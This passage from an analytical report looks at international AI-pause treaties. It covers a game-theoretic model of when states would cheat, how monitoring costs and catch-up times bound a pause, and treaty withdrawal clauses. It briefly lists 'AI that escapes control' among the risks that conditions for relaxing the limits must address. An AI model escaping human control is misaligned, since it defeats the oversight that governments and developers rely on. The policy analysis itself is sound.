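The longer the pause has lasted, the more compute the follower has when it starts to cheat. It would need 8.61 months to catch up if it started after one year and 5.74 months if it started after two, even though the visible gap between the countries would be the same. A fixed deadline for inspectors to detect cheating would therefore become too long as the pause went on. Ten months, for example, would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late after a year.

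Gan then gives each outcome an invented value for each country. Both get 2.5 if they pause and 1 if they race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. When the chance of timely discovery is *q*, cheating does not pay if

3.2(1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* ≤ 2.5, or *q* ≥ 0.32

A 32 per cent chance of discovery is therefore enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, which other governments might find unacceptable.

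If monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of detecting it within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to be 32 per cent, *m* has to be 0.383/*w*. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Pausing is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

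| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of monitoring that deters cheating | Worth paying (limit 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden would outweigh what either country gained from the pause, so both would rather race. Even before then, they might not cooperate, because a race is also a stable outcome in the model.

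These numbers are illustrative. Gan took several of them from the AI Futures Project's own judgments and chose the countries' payoffs and the monitoring costs without empirical evidence. The model is more useful for showing what would lengthen or shorten a pause, as in the next table.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
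| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on diffusion | Never |

Safety research helps because it makes pausing more valuable. In Gan's simulation, an agreement requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe in a full 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the payoffs raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months.

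A treaty that lets China catch up in chips could make a pause harder to enforce. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind in ability, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much as assumed, though, the two countries could at least begin a pause.

Gan's results depend heavily on some of the assumptions. Gan counts a follower as winning once it passes the paused leader, but in one simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of ability first. If winning meant reaching that level first, the follower's cheating would not be decisive. Gan also sets the response window for cheating by the leader at 12 months. If that window shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

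The payoffs also assume much less danger than the simulation does. With the simulation's 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, a leader that caught the follower cheating early in the pause would rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart would not be credible. An agreement could then hold only from month 6.1, when safety research had made racing less dangerous, until month 10.4.

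The model also differs from Plan A. Its example is a 36-month pause that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and Plan A pauses at a later stage. Forethought's figures for Plan A imply that the world's compute would double about every 13 months between 2033 and 2040, roughly half as fast as Gan assumes. At that rate, if Gan's other figures held, the follower's research capacity would take about 40 months to grow as much as it does in the first 18.9 months of the example. The agreement would still probably end before a five-year pause was over.

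In Gan's model, only the growth of compute shortens the window, so a treaty that froze the stock of chips would keep it from shrinking. In its suggestions for further work, *Plan A* acknowledges that a version that mainly limited compute instead of algorithms would leave less computing power ready for a sudden race and be easier to enforce. In practice, though, better algorithms would also shorten the window, and counting chips cannot stop algorithms from improving.

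### Withdrawal clauses

A state can also lawfully escape a treaty's limits by withdrawing. Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice (Finke incorrectly gives six) if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events to the other members and the Security Council. Article 19 of the Montreal Protocol requires no reason, but a country can withdraw only after four years under the treaty's first limits, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. No country has left the Protocol.

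North Korea is the only state to have used the NPT's withdrawal clause. It suspended its first withdrawal in June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. When it resumed the withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed it owed the other members only one more day's notice. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea to be violating the treaty, but North Korea has built nuclear weapons regardless.

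Finke examined the exit terms of nine treaties, including the NPT, the Montreal Protocol, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. The terms dealt mainly with states that wanted to leave early, and none set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. This gap matters more for a compute treaty, because most proposals treat their limits as a way to buy time. Governments would want to know what would have to happen before they could lift the limits.

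Finke finds problems with each obvious way to decide when the treaty should end. If it ended on a fixed date, developers could prepare for a burst of training as soon as it expired. If it ended after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one, and a lack of incidents under the limits would be little evidence of safety without them. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might weigh the risks differently.

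Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes control. If governments could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Like the 1985 Vienna Convention, the agreement would leave important terms until later, but its limits on AI would apply from the start.

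Any member could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre for the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice immediately would be free to respond by the time the outside country finished building. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

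Four months is less reassuring when the country leaving already has a large data centre. With 100,000 chips, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the first month after its notice expired. Giving notice is still much safer than cheating in secret, because the other countries can prepare at once. But notice protects them only if inspectors stay until the last day of the notice period.

### What a late response can undo

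Governments can reverse some nuclear breaches long after they happen. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. IAEA inspectors then compared the country's production records with the uranium that remained. South African scientists still knew how to build a bomb, but the inspectors could account for the material needed to make one.

The ozone layer recovers much more slowly, but the CFCs in the air eventually break down without anyone having to collect them.

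Copied weights do not degrade over time, and nobody can recall them. Even a model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive. A government that admitted to a forbidden training run could surrender the chips and delete the file in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could not prove that it had kept no copy. Other countries could still use controls on data centres to limit how widely the government ran the model, but they would have to maintain them for as long as the model remained dangerous.
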